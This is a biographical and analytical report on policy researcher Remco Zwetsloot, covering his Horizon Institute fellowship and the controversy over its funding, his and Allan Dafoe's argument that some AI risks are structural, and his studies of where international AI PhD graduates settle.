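# Remco Zwetsloot on structural AI risk and AI talent policy

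## Remco Zwetsloot's career and the background to his work

Remco Zwetsloot is a political scientist who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and on the supply of people who build and regulate it. In a 2019 essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, he and Allan Dafoe argued that AI can cause harm through the incentives it creates, even when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. He has also produced a series of studies of where AI researchers train, work and settle, along with proposals for US immigration policy. Most of those studies come from his years at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank he helped launch. Since 2022 he has mainly worked at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit he co-founded, which trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in Congress,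 federal agencies and think tanks.

### Yale, Oxford and OpenAI

Zwetsloot earned a bachelor's degree in social science at University College Roosevelt in the Netherlands. CSET also lists an MPhil in international relations from Oxford and an MPhil in political science from Yale.

Published accounts of his doctorate disagree. Lawfare's *Remco Zwetsloot*, an author biography from his time at Georgetown, describes him as a doctoral student in political science at Yale, while CSET's later biography describes him as a doctoral scholar at Oxford. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank, announced his appointment in October 2021, it said he was still completing a PhD in international relations at Oxford (CSIS, 2021). Two years later he told an interviewer for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that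 he had worked at OpenAI "after my PhD". But the OpenAI job dates from 2018, so if CSIS was right, he had not yet finished his PhD when he worked there.

Only one source, the profile *Remco Zwetsloot* on The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts, lists a finished Oxford doctorate. The profile is weak evidence because it also wrongly assigns his CSIS trustee fellowship to CSET. He most likely began a doctorate at Yale, left with the MPhil, and moved to Oxford, where he was close to finishing in late 2021. He may well have finished since.

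During these years he became a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By his own account, his doctoral work had little to do with technology at first. He became convinced that AI might have a large effect on society and wanted to help make that effect good. In 2018 he spent a few months at OpenAI. CSIS and The Org give his title there as policy analyst and he describes himself as a contractor, which could both be accurate. He told the Chronicle that he had always wanted to do policy, and his next job was in Washington.

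### CSET and the AI workforce

CSET opened in 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and then became head of the RAND Corporation. Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before the launch and another $42 million in 2021. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that Open Philanthropy was still the largest donor and that CSET alone decided what to research and recommend.

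Zwetsloot was on the founding team and ran the group that studied the AI workforce. He told the Chronicle that the group studied how the United States could get more of the scientists, engineers and product managers it needs to lead in AI, both across the economy and inside government. CSIS credits the group with more than a dozen reports on AI and semiconductor workers, and says that White House reports, congressional testimony and the National Security Commission on AI cited his work. CSIS wrote this while introducing him as a new hire, and the citations are evidence that officials had access to his work, but not that it changed a decision.

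Much of this research concerns foreign students who take advanced degrees in the United States. They normally arrive on a student visa, and after the degree, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets them work for a limited time on that same visa. To stay longer, they usually need an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for specialised jobs. Most employers are subject to an annual cap on these visas. The last stage is the green card, which gives permanent residency. Some people skip a stage, but many graduates go through all of them, and someone who wants to remain may have to leave or give up at any point. For example, OPT may run out before an H-1B comes through, or a worker may tire of waiting for a green card.

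This is why it matters how researchers count the people who stay. A stay rate is the share of international graduates who still live in the country a given time after their degree, such as five years. An intention-to-stay rate is the share who say, around graduation, that they plan to remain. If 85 out of 100 graduates say they intend to stay and 75 of them live in the country five years later, the intention-to-stay rate is 85% and the five-year stay rate is 75%. Intentions are available at once, so they reflect changes of mood among this year's graduates, but they cannot account for a visa refusal two years later. Stay rates record what people did, but they describe a class that graduated years ago under older rules. The stay rate can also be the higher of the two, because some graduates who plan to leave end up staying. CSET published briefs of both kinds under Zwetsloot. One, from April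 2020, covered the intentions of international PhD graduates by field and nationality. A later one used the National Science Foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients to find out how many had stayed.

In October 2021 Zwetsloot moved to CSIS as a trustee fellow in its International Security Program. He worked on the technology workforce, immigration of scientists and engineers, technology competition with China, and research security, meaning measures against the theft or unwanted transfer of research to foreign states. This largely continued his work at Georgetown. The Org lists him as an adjunct fellow at CSIS from 2021 onwards, but by 2022 he was running the fellowship that became Horizon.

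### From a hiring problem to the Horizon Institute

The idea for Horizon came out of recruiting at CSET. In 2019, Zwetsloot did research at the new think tank and helped hire its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, and hiring them felt risky. It was often easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a loss for both government and CSET. He tried to advise the technical applicants he turned away and connect them with others, but found few programmes to send them to. He later cited TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which both fund technical fellows in Congress, as programmes that did exist.

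Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It blames the shortage on slow and confusing federal hiring as well as pay.

Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive the money, so the foundation incubated the project and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of fellows. After one round, he judged that policy offices wanted fellows and that enough people would apply. He and Joan Gass set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit in 2022.

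The fellowship has three phases, which he described to the Chronicle in 2023. Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible host organisations, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. In the third phase, fellows work full time at the host for one or two years while Horizon covers the cost. They can spend one year at a think tank and the other in Congress or an agency, in either order. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to pay the salary of someone placed in a federal office.

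In 2023, most Horizon fellows received a base salary of $105,000 and a health-insurance stipend, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, received $70,000. Zwetsloot deliberately kept the pay well below industry levels because Horizon wants fellows to take permanent government jobs afterwards, and a higher salary would attract people who would leave when it stopped. When Rutgers advertised the 2027 cohort to its students in 2026, the fellowship still offered one to two years of funding for full-time policy work in Washington.

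Evidence on Horizon's results is limited and comes mostly from sympathetic sources. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 fellows at the time of its assessment, all of whom had found a host, and reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The current and former fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. But Horizon selects people who already want such careers, and nobody has compared them with similar applicants who were not selected. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. In 2023, Zwetsloot gave the example of a fellow who helped to run the free COVID test and mask programme at the Department of Health and Human Services, but he expected most of the benefits to be long-term and "nebulous". He also said that fellowships are too small to meet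 the need and that government should have permanent staff with this expertise.

Zwetsloot's view of what technical people lack has shifted a little since his time at CSET. In *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute* (2026), written for Horizon's newsletter, he argues that academics put off moving into policy because they think they must first know the full answer on a topic such as China. He thinks they need to know much less and should be "consciously incompetent", which means knowing enough about AI to see quickly what else they have to find out, and from whom. If he is right, a few weeks' training and some introductions, which is roughly what the fellowship provides, would remove part of the risk he saw in 2019 in hiring such people.

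Horizon has also started to place people faster. In June 2026 it announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which would place experienced technical and policy staff in federal offices as soon as possible. Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026) identifies the offices that must carry them out. Some of those offices are badly understaffed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has several of the new tasks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

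The record does not support the descriptions of Zwetsloot that place him in the US government. Neither CSIS nor CSET mentions a government post, and The Org lists none. The confusion may arise because Horizon's fellows work in government. In May 2026 the policy podcast ChinaTalk introduced him as Horizon's co-founder, and in June *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), from the charity directory fundsforNGOs, named him and Gass as co-executive directors.

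### The dispute over Horizon's funding

Horizon attracted little public notice until October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in offices that were shaping AI law. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

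Politico's sources made two complaints, the first about priorities. Open Philanthropy has long worried about catastrophic risks from future AI, and it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often treats such risks as a high priority. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's fellows would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and towards licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet.

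The other complaint was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws that might benefit the funder's backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) repeated the charge in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and called the influence covert. That word overstates the secrecy of the placements, since Politico had found many of them on Horizon's public website.

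Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not promote any policy agenda. He said Horizon did not test whether applicants believed in long-term dangers from AI or steer fellows towards particular offices in Congress. The following month, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts set their own agenda and that Horizon takes no policy positions. It also refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. When asked about fellows who come from large AI companies, he said some former employees are among the companies' sharper critics.

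These answers deal fairly well with the suspicion that a donor tells fellows what to do. Politico's examples concerned where fellows worked and who paid them. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators close to Schumer, said that senior aides always supervised the fellow in his office, though Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The answers are less convincing on how fellows were selected. According to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that Politico found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". Under the same document, ideological diversity was welcome and candidates did not need a particular worldview, and the wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's own description of the programme. Still, a funder can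 shape what Congress hears without instructing anyone, by paying for people who already find its concerns important.

Horizon's other weak point is its dependence on one source of money. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of its budget still came from Open Philanthropy, though he told the Chronicle that the institute now had to raise funds widely. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which appeared after August 2025, reported that Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift could have funded more than four years at that rate. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon accepts no government or corporate money, which rules out donations from AI companies but does not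 reduce its reliance on one family's foundations.

The Examiner's complaint, unlike Raji's, was about export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. The newspaper pointed to two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention work on such controls. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The article counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and quoted Horizon's statement that the host organisation entirely drives a fellow's work. The count makes it hard to call Horizon partisan, but it does not address Stretton's objection to the funder's interest in the policy, which applies whichever party's office a fellow joins.

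## The argument that some AI risks come from structure

In early 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in their Lawfare essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses much of how technology causes harm. The essay introduced what many people now call structural risk. Dafoe directed the Oxford centre where Zwetsloot was an affiliate.

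### The Lawfare essay

They define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Someone might fake a video to disrupt an election, or turn a drone that recognises targets into a flying bomb. People worried about misuse look for ways to keep dangerous tools from bad actors, such as reviewing AI research before publication. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. To prevent such accidents, people try to build systems that humans can understand and that do not fail badly in new circumstances.

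Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to this work, but they argued that both views tend to focus on the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policies then target that link too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain often starts much earlier, with something that made the harmful act attractive or the failure likely, and governments could also intervene there.

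Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the misuse and accident views by asking how much the danger would fall if one person or organisation behaved differently. The misuse and accident views both assume it would fall a good deal if, say, a terrorist lost access to drones or an engineer took more care. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The slope represents what social scientists call "structure", the environment and incentives in which people act.

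AI can change that structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe first illustrate how technology can do this with the railways that European armies relied on before the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case does not prove the mechanism.

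Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike forces, weapons that could survive a first attack and retaliate. If AI makes it much easier to collect and process data, a state might be able to find and destroy an enemy's missiles and submarines. A state that fears this has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. Any resulting war might involve no AI weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is, but it fits the one-agent test well. Replacing a nervous leader with a calm one would help in that crisis, but the weapons would remain vulnerable and the next crisis would bring the same pressure.

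They see a similar danger in cyber operations, where AI may help attackers more than defenders and give states a reason to break into each other's networks early. They also give economic examples, where AI may favour big companies, encourage employers to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell.

Incentives also shape AI systems. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the vehicle had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the vehicle look worse than competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot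 and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers might have helped, but that preventing such crashes also requires changing the pressures engineers face.

The Uber crash fits the one-agent test less well than the nuclear case. If the engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. They might have left the brake on if the chief executive had promised to keep the unit. Each of these changes involves a single agent. The case still shows that a purely technical investigation would miss why people disabled a working safety system. To show that the risk was structural in the stronger sense, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also need evidence that engineers elsewhere make similar choices under the same market pressure.

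Within a country, regulation and liability law can change every company's incentives at once, though regulators often lack money and expertise. Changing incentives is harder between countries, because there is no authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. Work still expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

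The essay proposes bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy alongside the engineers, ethicists and biotechnology experts, because they study how war, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. It also proposes starting to build collective norms and institutions, since one company or country often cannot remove a risk that comes from everyone's incentives. This would require agreement on the problem and on where to draw lines, the technical means to check compliance, and the political means to punish violations. Its evidence that rivals can do this is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States had left the missile treaty in 2002, and the essay claims only that such agreements staved off the dangers "at least for a while".

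### The quarrel with the "AI arms race"

Three months earlier, Zwetsloot had criticised a belief that can itself make competition more dangerous. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, which he wrote with Toner and Ding for Foreign Affairs in November 2018, reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*. Lee, a venture capitalist who once led Google China, predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. He argued that the main breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened, so success would now go to whoever turned it into products. He also thought that data had become more important than elite researchers. In his view, both trends would favour China, with its hungry entrepreneurs and huge number of internet users.

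Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding disputed both trends. They argued that deep learning had advanced through a series of small and medium-sized innovations, which were still coming, so America's strength in basic research would continue to matter. Data on Chinese consumers is useful for predicting what those consumers want, but it is far from clear that it helps an army. They also thought that Lee was too impressed by state projects. China's semiconductor fund, which other analysts had valued at $150 billion, had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017.

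They feared that such exaggeration would encourage people to see AI as a contest that one country must lose. A return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or inadvertently spread dangerous capabilities, and would probably harm national security. This is close to the structural argument, except that the pressure comes from beliefs about a rival. They did not deny that the countries compete, and they supported more basic research and measures against illicit technology transfer. Two months earlier, CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had taken a middle position, predicting many AI arms races among many countries rather than a single contest between the United States and China.

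People who find the framing accurate point to what AI could do for a state's power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could significantly amplify that power, and that this is why the United States and China invest so much in it. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* describes AI as an existential priority for the Chinese Communist Party and warns that China could overtake the United States in applying it within a decade. On this view, the rivalry is real whatever people call it, and American restraint could give an authoritarian state the advantage. Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion directly contradicts the Lawfare essay's second proposal, at least where the proposed institutions would limit military AI.

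The forecasts that worried Zwetsloot and his co-authors have had mixed results. They quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, who had said China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still put American models ahead, though rarely by more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). So Schmidt was wrong about the best models, but Lee's prediction that China would come close has held up better than the review suggested. American limits on chip exports may explain part of the remaining gap. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and the historian Chris Miller both defend those limits as a way to slow China.

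The race framing has become official policy. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* notes that the Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", and objects that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. The Biden administration had also come to see AI as a race with China, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET among the organisations that appear to have shaped that administration's thinking. Zwetsloot's former employer may therefore have strengthened the framing he criticised, although the article refers to the think tank as a whole, not to his own work.

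### Is structure a separate kind of risk?

The most common criticism of structural risk is that it is hard to tell apart from the other two kinds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, tries to resolve this using a talk by Zwetsloot. It treats structure primarily as a perspective. On this view, any risk can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much those causes matter in a given case. For example, if researchers publish a language model to advance their careers and someone uses it to spread misinformation, the harm involves both misuse and incentives.

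The post's author later came to doubt that the concept was useful. A reader had objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, because the engineers must have realised that the car would be less safe. The author mostly agreed, and replied that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from all three. The author now thought that labelling each risk by what it "mostly" comes from was an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". One comment suggested using the legal scale instead, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale describes the Uber engineers better than "accident" does, but it grades what one person knew and wanted, so it cannot explain why many people in the same position would make the same choice.

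The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the older pair of terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). He complained that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when developers had not taken an obvious risk seriously. He also thought the word leads people to expect more careful developers to solve the problem, and to overlook the incentives against caution. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the words had the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, Shah wrote, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger accepted this as a good point about rhetoric, but still thought "structural" often described reality better.

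Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction, arguing that newcomers need it because they often assume that warnings about AI killing people are about somebody ordering it to. The word "accident" is used for the case in which the AI's makers did not want this.

Much of this dispute is about the connotations of one word, and the Lawfare essay does not depend on them. Shah's worry is more serious, because a company could use "structural pressure" as an excuse. But explaining the Uber engineers' decision by their incentives does not make them or their managers blameless. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name legal liability, which holds somebody responsible, as a way to change incentives.

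The objection that the concept is vague is stronger if structure is a category of risk than if it is a perspective on risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want structure to "complement" the other two views, and they apply it to an apparent accident, so overlap is part of their argument. But they also invite readers to treat it as a category, since they introduce the idea with "other kinds of risk" that do not fit the dichotomy and write of "structural risks" at the end. The one-agent test is also loose. It does not specify how large a change in risk counts or which agents to consider, and a president or a regulator is a single agent who might change the incentives of a whole industry. The test is useful for comparing remedies, such as better training for one company's engineers and a rule for all companies, but much less useful for sorting risks.

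Recent research on competition mostly supports using structure as a perspective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation or earlier deployment, rather than being a separate initiating event. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts who could revise their answers after seeing one another's comments, treats competitive dynamics as a separate risk. But one expert revised their scores because severe harms of other kinds can be traced back to competition.

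The argument also has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race. Falling behind made unsafe choices more likely. Unlike a single crash, an experiment can put many people under the same pressure, but these participants were playing an idealised game, not running a laboratory.

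### How the meaning changed

The structural perspective became a category of risk within months. In July 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* listed "structural risks" alongside accidents and misuse, and limited the term to AI's broader impact on society and its institutions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses a similar definition, and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) only lists the three kinds. A definition limited to AI's effects on society covers the nuclear example but excludes the Uber crash, in which society's incentives affected the AI system.

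Kyle Kilian restores that half in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised in May 2025), which divides structural risk into "antecedent structural causes", "antecedent system causes" and "deleterious feedback loops". These categories seem to cover both directions of influence in the Lawfare essay, plus the cases in which each reinforces the other. Kilian also treats misuse and system failures as more immediate events that larger forces influence, which is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant. He proposes to map and simulate those forces, a research programme that the 2019 essay lacked.

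*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. It uses the term "structural risk" in two ways. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe is a co-author, as is Rohin Shah, who had disputed the word with Krueger. The paper's summary extends the one-agent test to AI systems, defining structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

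The body of the paper cites the Lawfare essay but defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract them. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. AI companions that distract people from real relationships fit the paper's definition, although one company could improve its own product. A nuclear crisis fits it poorly, because it may leave very little time and a state that strikes first intends the attack. The paper's discussion of mistakes includes military AI that competition pushes into use too early, though Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap and are not a categorisation. They leave structural risks out of the plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily provide. This agrees with the Lawfare essay about who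 has to act, but it also means that the company's technical plan does little about the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, listed labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment and privacy among the "systemic" risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defined such risks as results of the widespread deployment of highly capable AI and covered only labour markets and human autonomy. Some of these overlap with the Lawfare essay's economic examples, but the definition depends on how widely people use AI, not on the incentives it creates. The report separately discusses the pressure to put speed before safety as an obstacle to managing risk.

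The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" another meaning: large-scale effects that come specifically from the most capable general-purpose models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces this definition. A major accident can therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, regardless of the incentives behind it.

### One company slows down

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values and intentions. The one-agent test is relevant to this decision. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months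 apart.

This report, not Zwetsloot, applies the test to this case. Suppose the danger depends mainly on when dangerous capabilities first arrive anywhere. If a rival is level with Anthropic, those capabilities will arrive at about the same time even if Anthropic delays by six weeks. The risk is then structural in the essay's sense, because one company's restraint leaves it almost unchanged. If Anthropic leads by more than six weeks, its delay could postpone their arrival by the full six weeks. But a much longer delay would add little, since a rival would overtake Anthropic within months.

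The test concerns the level of risk as well as its timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal and better aligned, the danger from that model could fall even if nothing is delayed.

People in the industry describe their situation in structural terms. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared it to the game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better by cooperating. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that companies must coordinate to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. His November essay calls for mandatory testing and for rules that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves. Such rules would bind Anthropic's American competitors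 too, the kind of domestic solution Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that domestic rules are enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei also takes competition with China seriously, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

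One company's restraint might also influence the others. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI wants to pace development too. If Anthropic's six-week delay makes it easier for OpenAI to slow down, the total effect could be much larger than that of the delay alone. A one-agent test that holds everyone else's behaviour fixed would leave out this effect.

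## What records and surveys show about where AI researchers go

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disagreed with Kai-Fu Lee and argued that America's strength in basic research would still matter in AI. If they were right, it also matters where the researchers live. In 2019 many people in Washington believed that foreign graduates, especially Chinese ones, were leaving the United States in growing numbers.

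Zwetsloot examined the evidence for this belief in an article on Good Authority, a political science website. People usually cited China's education ministry, which reported that eight students came home in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. But the ministry counted Chinese students in every country, subject and degree level, and Zwetsloot knew of no documentation of its methods. A 2018 report by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wrongly stated that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) left the United States after their degrees.

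### Career histories of AI PhDs

For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which CSET published in December 2019, Zwetsloot and his team collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI PhDs at US universities. Around 90% of the international graduates took their first job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans.

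The team found no sign of a recent decline. In both 2014 and 2018, about 90% of new graduates stayed to work. The five-year figure is less useful for spotting trends, because the histories cover people who graduated between 2014 and 2018, and only the earliest of those classes had been out of university for five years when the study appeared. Zwetsloot acknowledged on Good Authority that recent graduates might still take American jobs at the same rate but plan to leave sooner.

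Fewer than 20 of every 100 international AI graduates leave the United States within five years. Less than a fifth of those who leave go to China, or fewer than four of the original 100. Most of the others go to US allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea.

The share of Chinese students who go home could be higher than 4%, because most of the 100 are not Chinese. In computer science, the closest field in federal data, Chinese citizens earned about 37% of the PhDs awarded to foreigners between 2015 and 2017. If AI is similar, and everyone who moves to China is Chinese, then up to four of about 37 Chinese graduates return, or roughly 11%. This fits the direct figure from the study. According to a Foreign Policy article that CSET quotes, it found that 91% of Chinese AI PhDs were still in the United States after five years, so 9% had left for China or elsewhere.

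The study also analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals. About 70% of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for green cards had studied at US universities, so losing students would also mean losing much of the later workforce. Visa rules may also affect where graduates who stay in the US work. Among graduates who joined the private sector, more than 40% of Americans worked at small companies, but less than 20% of foreigners did. CSET attributes this gap to the cost and slowness of visa sponsorship, which are harder for a startup to absorb than for Google. That is plausible, but the career records are also consistent with foreign graduates preferring large employers.

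### Plans at graduation and homes years later

The career histories covered only AI and only a few years. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) covers a longer period, using the National Science Foundation's annual census of new PhDs. Graduates report where they intend to live the following year, and about 92% answer. In 2017, 87% of international graduates in computer science planned to stay in the United States, as did 85% in engineering and 69% in agriculture, the lowest of the seven fields. Between 2000 and 2017, the rate held steady or rose slightly in every field.

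Chinese graduates were an exception to the trend. Across all STEM fields, the share who planned to stay fell from 95% in 2000–2005 to 87% in 2012–2017, with most of the fall before 2010. Over the same period, the number of Chinese graduates rose from about 2,700 to 4,600 a year, so the number planning to leave grew from roughly 140 to 600 a year. This may help explain why so many people thought there was an exodus, even though most graduates still planned to stay.

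*China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, counts 31 scientists who returned to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of those who returned over the period came from the United States. The rise matters for Chinese science, but on its own it does not show that a larger share of Chinese scientists in America are leaving.

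The census question also covers only one year, so a graduate who plans to work for a year and then go home counts as staying. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) used the foundation's Survey of Doctorate Recipients to find out who had stayed, among about 178,000 international students who had earned STEM PhDs between 2000 and 2015. In February 2017, 77% of them lived in the United States, including 90% of the Chinese, 87% of the Indians and 66% of everyone else. The rate for computer science and mathematics together was 76%, but the brief gives no separate figure for AI.

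Comparing the two briefs shows that a high intention-to-stay rate is better evidence of long-term retention for some nationalities than for others. Among Chinese graduates of 2000–2005, about 95% had planned to stay in the United States and about 94% lived there in 2017. For Indians the figures are 93% and 89%. For all other nationalities together, about 70% had planned to stay, but only about 60% were still there. Consistent with this, Corrigan and colleagues also found that the few Chinese and Indian graduates who leave mostly do so straight after their degrees, while others leave gradually over the years.

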